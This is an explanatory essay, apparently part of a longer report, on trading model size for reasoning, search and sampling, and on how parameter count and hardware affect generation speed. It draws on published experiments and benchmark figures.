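Language models are harder to test, because they usually write out some steps even when not asked to. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests models by letting them reason in writing, then deleting the reasoning before they answer. The first experiments used small transformers on the cup problem, where theory predicts the result. Networks that wrote down the running order after each rearrangement solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128. Without those notes, their accuracy fell to chance.

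They then tested open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME and on MATH-500, another set of competition problems. Deleting the reasoning lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, since the final pass could still extract the answer from them, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as deleting all the reasoning.

So intuition contributes very little when models of this size solve hard mathematics problems. The experiment doesn't show how much it could contribute, because nobody knows the best score a single pass could reach on AIME. These models had also learned to answer after reasoning at length, and a model that had practised answering at once would probably score higher without reasoning. The size of the drop doesn't measure intuition either, since a model that scores higher with reasoning can fall further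 without it.

In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested models on fairly easy mathematics problems and made them answer immediately. He estimated how long a person would take to solve a problem that a model had an even chance of solving. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, this was about three and a half minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are a weak point because he had a language model estimate them. The trend also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in training too, and Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes.

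OpenAI trained all sizes of GPT-3 on about the same amount of the same text, so they can be compared with one another. The 175-billion-parameter version could add longer numbers without written steps than the 13-billion-parameter version could, but it also had 96 layers rather than 40, so the improvement could have come from either depth or width.

Verbal reasoning seems to depend less on written steps. Two leading models lost few points on the LSAT when Ku switched off their written thinking. LSAT questions are short, and much of their difficulty is in seeing which assumption an argument depends on. A model may be able to spot that assumption in one pass, but not carry out the twenty steps of an olympiad problem in one pass.

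### Running the same layers again

If a single pass is limited by its depth, a developer can add depth without adding parameters. A looped network sends its results back through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Twelve layers used three times give 36 successive steps with the parameters of only twelve layers. The network still does as much arithmetic as one with 36 separate layers, so looping saves memory but not computation. The tiny puzzle solvers described earlier use a version of looping that produces a complete draft answer in each round.

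In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) argue that many reasoning problems need a lot of depth but not many parameters. They prove that a looped network, which runs the same layers repeatedly, can imitate steps of written reasoning with an equal number of loops. In their experiments on artificial reasoning problems, looped networks did nearly as well as ordinary networks of the same total depth, whose layers were all separate.

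On some problems, looping even works better than having separate layers. *Inside the Loop* (2026) tested networks on a task in which each item in a list points to another, and the network has to find the item reached after a given number of jumps. Looped networks learned the task, and each loop took them further along the chain of jumps. Ordinary networks with the same number of successive steps failed, even with eight times as many parameters. An ordinary network has to learn how to make a jump separately in each layer that needs it, while a looped one learns it once and reuses it.

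Looping helps much less with knowledge. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) compared a small 12-layer network with a looped version and with a network of 36 separate layers. The mathematics column gives how many bits a network needs to encode each byte of mathematical text, so lower is better:

| Network | Commonsense questions right | Bits per byte, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, used once | 47.7% | 2.16 |
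| 12 layers, each used up to 3 times | 50.1% | 1.69 |
| 36 separate layers | 52.3% | 1.80 |

The looped network did best on mathematics but got only about half of the larger network's improvement on commonsense questions, which depend more on what a network has learned about the world. Allowing up to five loops instead of three made the mathematics result slightly worse. The networks had about 200 million parameters and were trained on 14 billion tokens, and the advantage might not hold at a thousand times that size.

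Other experiments have found the same difference between reasoning and recall. According to *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), looping doesn't raise the storage limit of about 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found. Passing through the same parameters again can't retrieve a fact they don't store, but it can help a network combine stored facts when one lookup depends on another. To answer "Where was the director of this film born?", for example, the network has to identify the director before it can look up the birthplace.

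If looping keeps working in large models, a small cognitive core could have as much depth as it needs, and the strongest remaining reason to make it larger would be to store more facts and patterns.

### Size or training?

The chess transformers show that size improves intuition when everything else stays the same, but other choices can matter just as much. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI that must be vastly larger than any of Ruoss and colleagues' networks, was rated 1,755 against programs on Lichess, while their 9-million-parameter network was rated 2,054. The small network was trained on billions of chess moves evaluated by Stockfish, whereas the language model was trained mostly on other kinds of text.

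A network's design also affects how well it plays. Silver and colleagues replaced the type of network used in the older AlphaGo with a newer type, trained both on the same games, and gained over 600 Elo points. They gained about 600 more by combining the two networks that had separately chosen moves and judged positions. By Neumann and Gros's rule, matching either gain through size alone would take a network about 50 times larger, though the rule comes from much simpler games and may not hold for Go.

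A larger network also helps only when it has enough data to learn from. With just 10,000 games, Ruoss and colleagues' networks with 7 million parameters or more began to memorise the training positions and do worse on new ones. The problem disappeared with 100,000 games. When data is less scarce, a larger network learns more from the same amount. Neumann and Gros found that larger networks played better than smaller ones after seeing the same number of positions.

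Du and colleagues found that language models with the same loss get similar test scores, whatever their size, which suggests that much of the benefit of size can be gained in other ways. This weakens the case that "big model smell" requires a big model, at least for abilities like those they tested. But a small model can store fewer patterns, and more training can't help once its capacity is full. An experienced doctor who senses that a patient is seriously ill draws on thousands of earlier cases, and a network would have to store something comparable to make the same judgement in one pass.

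## Can planning and longer thinking replace a larger network?

A small network can make up for weak intuition by doing more work on each problem, much as a doctor who can't intuit a diagnosis can still list the possible illnesses, order tests and rule them out one at a time. A model with 3 billion parameters can write 17 tokens with the arithmetic that a model with 50 billion active parameters needs for one. Whether those 17 tokens are more useful than the one depends on the problem, and especially on whether anyone can tell a good answer from a bad one.

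### Ways to think for longer

One way is to reason in writing before answering. The model can derive one step from another, run into a contradiction and go back.

In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question many times. It chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. A program then picks the most common answer (majority voting) or the answer that a checker scores highest (best-of-N). The attempts can run in parallel, so the user needn't wait longer, but no attempt can build on another.

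Board-game programs use tree search. A chess program considers its own moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves, so the program can follow only the promising ones. It estimates who is winning at the end of each sequence, then works backwards to choose a move, assuming both sides play their best moves. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network both identifies promising moves and estimates who is winning. Five seconds of search raised the program's rating more than 2,000 Elo points above that of the same network playing without search.

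### Trading training for search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones measured how much training a program can replace with search. The test game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and rated them by having them play each other.

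Ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. On the 9×9 board, it also let a program reach the same strength with about 15 times less search, until no search was left. These figures imply that doubling the search added roughly 130 points.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, and was surprised that compute for one could replace compute for the other at such an even rate. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

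Jones varied training computation both by enlarging the networks and by training them for longer, so the result doesn't measure how much search would replace a tenfold increase in parameters alone. Training is also done once, while search is repeated at every move. Extra training is therefore probably the better choice for a program that will play millions of games, and extra search for one that will play only a few.

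### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

The best chess programs divide their computation between intuition and search in very different ways. Stockfish relies on speed, and on the fastest hardware Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second. Its developers designed the network so that moving a piece changes only a few of the network's inputs, which lets the program update its previous result instead of running the whole network again.

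Leela Chess Zero puts far more computation into each position than Stockfish does. One of its networks has 240 million parameters and needs graphics chips to run at a useful speed. Leela follows the design of AlphaZero. In a match against Stockfish that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish searched about 60 million. Both Leela and Stockfish run on faster hardware now, but Leela still searches far fewer positions.

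Stockfish is slightly stronger than Leela. In the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish won 36 games, Leela won 21 and 43 were drawn, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). The gap is about 50 Elo points, though Leela lost one game by running out of time in a drawn position. Leela also lost the previous five finals to Stockfish, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100, according to a computer-chess forum thread, *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026). Leela did not reach the 2026 final, in which Stockfish beat another program, Reckless, by 59 to 41.

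So a very fast program with a simple evaluation and a much slower one with a sophisticated evaluation are within about 60 points of each other. This result doesn't show which approach uses computation more efficiently, because the two programs run on different kinds of chip.

A program with more time to think can benefit more from evaluating positions better than from examining more of them. In August 2026, even Stockfish's developers adopted a slightly slower network that evaluated positions better, because it won more at very long time limits, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026). Neumann and Gros suggest that AlphaZero's networks may have been too small. If their rule for Connect Four and Pentago also holds for chess and Go, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better after the same amount of training computation. They add that a time limit on each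 move is a good reason to prefer a smaller network.

Extra search also helps less as a program gets close to perfect play. Jones tested Hex networks with searches of 1 to 512 positions, and their strength levelled off near perfection. In chess, most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. Suppose a chess program draws 90% of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. It scores 45%, which puts it 35 Elo points below perfection. If doubling its search halves the losses, it gains about 17 points. A second doubling that halves them again adds only about 9. Very little office work or science is close to perfect, so something else is more likely to limit the gains from search there.

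### A small language model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test with language models in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition problems from MATH and also trained a checker, a network that scores each step of a solution. To teach it, they had the model finish partial solutions many times and recorded how often it reached the right answer.

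They compared best-of-N with beam search, a form of tree search. In beam search, the model writes several possible first steps, the checker scores them, and the model continues only from the best. This repeats for up to 40 rounds. They also trained the model to revise its own answers, using examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. Revision helped on average but turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the system still needed voting or a checker to choose among the versions.

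The best method depended on how hard the problem was. Easy problems benefited most from revising one answer repeatedly, and harder ones from a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Snell and colleagues matched ordinary best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation by choosing the method according to difficulty.

They then asked whether a developer should spend a fixed budget on a larger model or on more thinking. Enlarging a model M times multiplies the cost of both training and running it. A developer who keeps the small model can spend the difference on thinking, which lets it write

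M + 3(M − 1)/R

times as many tokens as the large model. Here R is the number of tokens the large model will write in use, divided by the number of training tokens. For a model 14 times larger, this gives:

| Tokens written in use ÷ training tokens | Thinking the small model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 260 times as many tokens |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

With light use, the small model beat the large one on easy and medium problems and on some fairly hard ones, but with heavy use it kept its advantage only on the easier problems. On the hardest fifth, extra thinking helped very little, and the larger model did better. Snell and colleagues defined difficulty by how often the small model succeeded in 2,048 attempts, so it almost never solved these problems.

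The comparison favored the small model because the large one answered without extra thinking. Snell and colleagues also didn't count the compute needed to estimate each problem's difficulty. Their result shows that thinking can replace a lot of size on problems a model can already sometimes solve, but not that a small model would do better than a large one if both had extra thinking.

### Splitting a budget between size and thinking

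Later work has produced more extreme results for small models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with well-chosen search, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, and a model with 7 billion beat DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH-500 and AIME. The best search method depended on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem. The checker is another network, so the whole system is larger than the model that writes the answers.

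Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kinetics* that such results overestimate small models because they count only arithmetic. A language model also keeps a record of all earlier tokens and normally rereads it for every new one, so doubling the length of its reasoning roughly quadruples the total amount it reads. Using a small model reduces this reading by much less than the model's size suggests. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, needs 3.5 GB to record 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of the model. The 32-billion-parameter version is over 50 times larger but needs only 8 GB.

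With this overhead included, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that a developer using Qwen3 should move up to a model with about 14 billion parameters before using longer reasoning or more attempts. Only the 14-billion and 32-billion versions benefited much from reasoning beyond 10,000 tokens. In another family of models, the threshold was 7 billion parameters.

Both thresholds can change as designs and training improve. Sadhukhan and colleagues also found that long reasoning takes far fewer computing resources when a model reads only selected parts of the record, and designs such as V4.1-Flash have since reduced the resources needed for long texts. VibeThinker-3B's results suggest that better training can make long reasoning worthwhile in a much smaller model, at least for mathematics.

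In 2026, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, came out firmly on the side of small models. They added the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

The new term G/k^γ shrinks as the model makes more attempts. With a fixed budget for answering, halving the network doubles the number of attempts it can make, so the best network under the formula is much smaller than Chinchilla's recommendation and is trained on much more text.

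Researchers tested this on 106 networks with 5 million to 901 million parameters. In one comparison, every network used the same amount of computation for training and the same amount for answering, so a 37-million-parameter network could make about 27 attempts at each question and a 901-million-parameter network only one. The small network solved 57.9% of simple reasoning questions, and the large one solved 18.4%.

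However, Roberts and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the attempts was right. On one of their tests, the network has to guess the last word of a passage. The small network got 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best network of a conventional size, but it had 27 guesses. In ordinary use, nobody would know which guess to accept. All the networks were also tiny by current standards, and naming a missing word is much simpler than doing an expert's work.

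These studies reach different conclusions partly because they count different resources. Roberts and colleagues count only arithmetic and let the developer train a small model for longer, while Sadhukhan and colleagues also count memory and take existing models as they are. The amount of thinking needed to replace a given number of parameters is not fixed. A developer with cheap memory, plenty of training text and a reliable way to check answers can use a much smaller model than one without them.

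### Recognising a good answer

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, fifty independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one right answer. But someone who can't tell which answers are right and picks one at random will still be right only 5% of the time.

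Majority voting helps if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting also fails for work such as a legal brief, because no two drafts are the same.

A checker that makes mistakes is better than nothing, but it sets a limit on what search can achieve. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a small share, f, of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. The probability that this answer is right is p ÷ (p + f(1 − p)):

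| Right on each attempt | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 33% | 83% |

More attempts can't raise these figures, because they also produce more wrong answers that the checker accepts. The weaker model also needs a checker ten times as strict to do about as well as the stronger one. A small model that makes many attempts therefore depends more on its checker than a large model that makes a few.

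Real checkers can do worse than this as the search gets more thorough, because the search finds answers that they mistakenly score highly. Snell and colleagues saw beam search settle on solutions that were padded with repetitive steps or only one or two steps long, because the checker scored them highly. On easy problems, a larger budget made beam search's results worse. A more elaborate search that looked several steps ahead before scoring generally did worse than the simpler methods with the same budget.

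Some fields have excellent ways to check an answer. The rules of chess determine who won, a programmer can run tests on code, and proof-checking software can verify every step of a formal proof. But code can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing, and a chess program has to judge most positions long before the rules determine a winner.

The results of a business strategy may take years to appear, and luck can hide whether the strategy was good. A model writing one therefore has to rely on its own judgement of its drafts, and if that judgement is poor, it can keep revising without improving them. Written reasoning can still help by organising the facts, and in tests by Zhou and colleagues it made summaries of conversations more complete. But models that reasoned for longer didn't necessarily write better summaries, and many failed to reason for longer about the more complex conversations.

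### How many steps before something goes wrong?

A day's work is usually a long chain of small tasks, and one mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step succeeds with probability p and any error ruins the run, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. Half of all runs therefore survive

ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

steps:

| Success rate per step | Steps that half of runs survive | Steps that nine in ten runs survive |
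|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to defend larger models against the complaint that each enlargement brings smaller gains.

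The experiment gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task was deliberately simple, requiring no outside knowledge or planning, so it measured only how reliably a model could carry out instructions.

Without written reasoning, most of the models with 8 to 32 billion parameters were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by the 15th turn even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for clearly more turns than smaller ones from the same family. Combining several attempts by a smaller model didn't reproduce this advantage, so size seems to add some reliability that repeated sampling can't easily replace.

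Written reasoning made an even bigger difference. When Sinha and colleagues named many words at once, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with about 670 billion and 1 trillion parameters, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without writing out steps. DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size as V3 but reasons first, could add over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

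A very short program could do this task without errors, and a modern agent would probably write one. Real work also offers more choices at each step, so the number of steps a model completes on this task is weak evidence of how many hours of office work it could complete.

### Errors that cluster and errors that get fixed

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of failing, independently of the others. In real work, difficulty varies from task to task, so an average success rate per step can be very misleading about long tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a success rate of 99.9% per step and the other half 90%. The average is about 95%, so the formula predicts that fewer than 1% of 100-step tasks will succeed. The actual figure is about 45%, because about 90% of the easy tasks succeed and almost none of the hard ones do.

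Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier answers, then measured its accuracy at the 100th turn. Accuracy fell as the record contained more errors, even for models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the record was correct. They suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

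Making models larger didn't fix this problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have it, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

The formula also treats every error as final, but people constantly make mistakes and fix them. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, the rate of errors that ruin a run falls to

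(1 − p)(1 − r).

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand ruins the run. Half of all runs then last at least 693 steps, compared with 69 without repair. A small model that checks its work could therefore complete longer runs than a larger one that makes fewer mistakes but doesn't check for them.

This works only if the agent can undo the mistake. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but an agent that has paid the wrong supplier may not get the money back. The agent also has to notice the mistake, which takes either a test that fails or enough knowledge to see that a result looks odd. An accountant might spot that a company's reported profit is ten times too high for its industry, while a small model that hasn't learned what profits are normal in that industry could add up every column correctly and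 still miss the error.

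## Does a larger network run more slowly?

A small network that has to write ten times as many tokens as a large one will finish first only if it writes more than ten times as fast. Small networks write faster, but the speedup is usually much smaller than the difference in size. The speed of a single copy depends mostly on how quickly the chips can fetch parameters from memory and exchange results with each other, because the arithmetic takes comparatively little time.

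### Fetching the parameters

An AI chip can hold only a tiny part of a large network right next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The rest sits in the chip's main memory, and the chip has to fetch it again for every token. Engineers call the amount a chip can fetch per second its memory bandwidth, and it limits how fast one copy of a model can write:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes fetched per token.

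Suppose a chip fetches 1 terabyte a second from memory and each parameter takes one byte. A dense model with 3 billion parameters must fetch 3 GB per token, so it can generate at most about 330 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters must fetch 32 GB per token, so it can generate at most about 31 tokens a second. If a developer divides that model evenly among eight chips, each chip fetches 4 GB per token, and the limit rises to 250 tokens a second, not counting the time the chips spend exchanging results.

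*How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (Steinhardt, 2022) shows that arithmetic adds little to the running time when a chip serves one user. In its example, a small stack of 16 layers runs on an Nvidia A100 chip. Fetching the parameters takes about 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

Companies fill the idle time by serving many users at once, which is called batching. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for every user's next token. With 256 users in Steinhardt's example, the fetching takes 350 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 400. The two can happen at the same time, so each user waits only slightly longer than a user served alone.

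For the same reason, a model reads much faster than it writes. All the tokens of a document are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them with each parameter it fetches. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. At full efficiency, the arithmetic for reading 8,000 tokens would take about a millisecond. At Steinhardt's figure of 250 milliseconds per word, a person would take about 25 minutes to read the same text.

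### Wide layers and deep stacks

Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by large tables of parameters, and several chips can split a table between them. Wider layers have bigger tables, but more chips can share them. Steinhardt concluded that with enough chips, the time for a forward pass depends on how many multiplications have to happen one after another, not on the network's width. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, he counted 160 such multiplications. At 4 to 5 microseconds each on a cluster of A100s, a forward pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds, which gives about 1,400 tokens a second.

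Companies serve models of that size much more slowly on Nvidia chips. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, attributes most of the slowdown to communication between chips. After each multiplication, the chips must combine their partial results before starting the next, and even a tiny message takes a fixed amount of time. Erdil counts four such rounds per layer. On Nvidia's H100 chips, each round takes about 7 microseconds for the exchange and 4 to start the next piece of work. A network with 80 layers therefore spends about 3.5 milliseconds per token on these delays alone, which would keep it below 300 tokens a second even if it had hardly any parameters.

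More chips shorten the fetching but lengthen the exchanges, so every network has an ideal number of chips for speed. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the shortest possible time per token for a large network is roughly

3 × (layers × delay per layer)^(2/3) × (time for one chip to fetch the whole network)^(1/3).

A developer can quadruple a network's parameters by doubling the width of every layer, which makes each token take about 1.6 times as long, or by quadrupling the number of layers, which makes each token take four times as long. Extra depth helps a network follow a long chain of steps in one pass, but it slows the network more than adding the same number of parameters through width.

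The simplified model gives these upper limits for dense networks on H100s:

| Network | Parameters | Most tokens per second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 966 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 234 | 26 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 148 | 42 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 86 | 79 |

Developers usually enlarge a network by adding both width and depth. Erdil calculates that the time per token then grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a dense network 100 times larger writes about ten times more slowly. Google's measurements of PaLM fit this well. The fastest times per token for the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. Erdil warns against reading too much into the agreement, because the simple model omits several effects that seem to cancel each other out.

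### Size that costs money instead of time

Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of this slowdown because their experts can run in parallel on different chips. In Erdil's full model, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active) has a top speed of 215 tokens a second on H100s. The dense Llama 3 70B reaches 189, and the dense Llama 3.1 405B reaches 122. These figures assume a single user and ignore cost.

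With many users, the chips have to fetch far more than the active parameters, because different tokens need different experts. If each token picks one expert in s at random, a batch of b tokens needs a share of the experts equal to

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b.

Kimi K3 uses one in 56 of its experts, or about 2%, for each token. Processing one token for each of 56 users takes about 64% of the experts, and for 200 users it takes 97%. A busy service therefore fetches nearly all of the 2.8 trillion parameters at every step. The lower limit based on active parameters applies only to a machine serving one user or a handful.

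The service can stay fast by using more chips, since each chip fetches only the experts it holds. Erdil also estimated the balance of speed and price that customers seem to prefer. At that balance, DeepSeek-V3 generates 116 tokens a second on 54 chips, while Llama 3 70B generates 107 on 7 chips. The extra parameters don't make DeepSeek-V3 slower, but they make it about four times as expensive to run, at $1.10 per million tokens compared with $0.27 for Llama.

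Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explained how companies choose this balance in a blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*. Nvidia's chips can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one parameter, a ratio that has stayed fairly stable over several generations. To keep the arithmetic circuits busy, a company needs about

300 × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

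users at once. For a model that uses an eighth of its parameters, that is 2,400. Pope says a company that served its users one at a time could pay a thousand times as much per token.

He also says a step commonly takes around 20 milliseconds, which gives each user about 50 tokens a second. A chip needs roughly 20 milliseconds to read its entire memory once. Companies fill the memory with parameters and users' texts, and a slower step would only give the chip time to read the same things twice. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, reading the whole memory takes about 15 milliseconds. Neither time depends on the size of the network, because a larger network fills more chips and each chip still reads its share in about the same time. This helps explain why Kimi K3 writes about as fast as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024, even though it is probably several times larger.

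A company can run a model faster by serving fewer users per chip and charging each of them more. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, customers paid six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. A million output tokens cost $150, compared with $40 for the newer Opus 5.5 in the same mode. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says the model and its abilities are the same at either speed.

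Epoch AI's example shows roughly how much size alone slows a well-equipped service. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB at half a byte per parameter, and the rack can fetch 576 terabytes a second, so one step should take 0.9 milliseconds. In 111 test runs of its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, the chips achieved about 30% of their advertised bandwidth, and each step had a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds. With those corrections, a step takes about 8 milliseconds, or roughly 125 tokens a second. A network twice as large would take about 11 milliseconds if the fixed delay stayed the same.

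Long texts add a delay that batching can't remove, because the model rereads a record of the earlier tokens at every step, and each user's record is different. For Mistral Large 2, Erdil calculates that the record of a 100,000-token text takes up 36 GB. The parameters take up 244 GB, but all the users share them. With more than seven such users, reading the records takes longer than reading the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is five times larger but needs only about a sixth as much memory per token of text, so it can be faster on long documents.

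### Getting more from each forward pass

Speculative decoding uses a small network to speed up a large one. The small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single forward pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. The system always keeps a drafted token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did. If the large model gives it half that probability, the system keeps it half the time. At the first rejection, the large model supplies its own token and the small one starts a new draft. This rule guarantees that the output has the same probability distribution as text written entirely by the large model, so the speedup does not reduce quality.

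If each drafted token has a probability a of passing, a draft of k tokens yields on average

(1 − a^k) ÷ (1 − a)

tokens per check. With an 80% chance and drafts of five tokens, that is about 3.4. Suppose the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one. Drafting and checking then take 1.5 times as long as one ordinary step, so the system writes 2.2 times as fast. Erdil found chances of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models, and his model predicts that drafting takes Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second at about the same price. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is that the best versions triple the writing speed.

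Diffusion language models start with a passage of blanks or random tokens and revise all of it several times, instead of writing one token after another. If 32 rounds are enough for a passage of 256 tokens, the model needs 32 forward passes instead of 256. But the model chooses the tokens it fills in during the same round independently of each other, so using too few rounds tends to cause mistakes.

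Storing the parameters in fewer bits also increases speed, though less than proportionally. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B generates 83 tokens a second at 16 bits per parameter, 99 at 8 bits and 122 at 4. Gwern lists several other ways to save time, including letting a network stop partway through its layers when a token is easy to predict, and training a model to reason in fewer words. A system could also reason about a user's likely replies while it waits.

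### Fast chips and the speeds of 2026

The chip company Groq avoids slow main memory by keeping the parameters in small, very fast memory on the chip. Each chip can fetch up to 80 terabytes a second, about 24 times as much as an H100. Yet in 2024, according to Erdil, Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips, because communication between chips still takes time. Each Groq chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs about 300 chips.

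Cerebras, another chip company, makes each chip from a whole wafer of silicon, which keeps much of the communication on the chip. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports that Spark, a programming model, writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. InfoQ's *OpenAI Codex-Spark Achieves Ultra-Fast Coding Speeds on Cerebras Hardware* (2026) puts the speed-up at about 15-fold. But Spark is also a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so the speed-up isn't all due to the chip. A stronger example is Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters. Cerebras claimed to serve it at 2,000 tokens a second (Willison, 2025).

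Nearly all current speed figures come from the companies selling the service. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists guaranteed minimum speeds, and typical speeds may be higher:

| Model | Total parameters | Tokens per second | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, fast mode | unpublished | over 100 | OpenAI's guarantee |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast mode | unpublished | over 80 | OpenAI's guarantee |
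| GPT-5.5, fast mode | unpublished | over 50 | OpenAI's guarantee |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 62 | reported at its launch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | unpublished | over 1,000 | OpenAI's claim, Cerebras chips |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 2,000 | Cerebras's claim from 2025 |

Sol costs 17 times as much per output token as Luna, which suggests that it is much larger, but OpenAI guarantees only a slightly higher speed for Luna. The choice of chip makes a far bigger difference to speed. Alderson, who blogs about software, mentions a public demonstration that runs at over 10,000 tokens a second. He finds anything above 100 fast and anything below 50 increasingly slow. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, companies considered 10 tokens a second good enough a few years ago, before models reasoned at length, because people can't read much faster.

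### Why clock rates mislead

An AI chip goes through nearly 2 billion cycles a second, so at 100 tokens a second it takes almost 20 million cycles to produce each token. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, which makes the chip's cycle rate about ten million times higher. Because each token takes so many cycles, that ratio is a poor guide to how much faster a machine thinks than a person.

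A chip has far fewer multipliers than a large network has parameters. An H100 can do a few hundred thousand multiplications per cycle, so it needs hundreds of thousands of cycles to use each of 100 billion parameters once, and more if memory can't supply them fast enough. In the brain, each synapse is a separate piece of hardware, and 100 trillion or more can work at the same time.

Counting successive steps gives a smaller ratio. If neurons fire at most 200 times a second, the brain can take at most about 200 steps a second in which each firing depends on the last. A network with 61 layers that writes 100 tokens a second runs 6,100 layers a second, about 30 times as many steps. Nobody knows how much of the work in a layer corresponds to one round of firing, so the factor of 30 isn't a ratio of thinking speeds either.

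The brain also has to cope with slow signals between neurons. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes suggests that the whole cerebellum is a massive workaround for this. If he is right, a machine with faster connections could do without some of the brain's hardware, which would make comparing individual parts even less useful.

### Slower tokens, but perhaps fewer of them

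Users care about how long it takes to get a correct answer. A larger model may write each token more slowly but still reach the correct answer sooner if it makes fewer mistakes along the way. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, for example, comes close to the larger V4-Pro on reasoning tasks only when it writes more thinking tokens.

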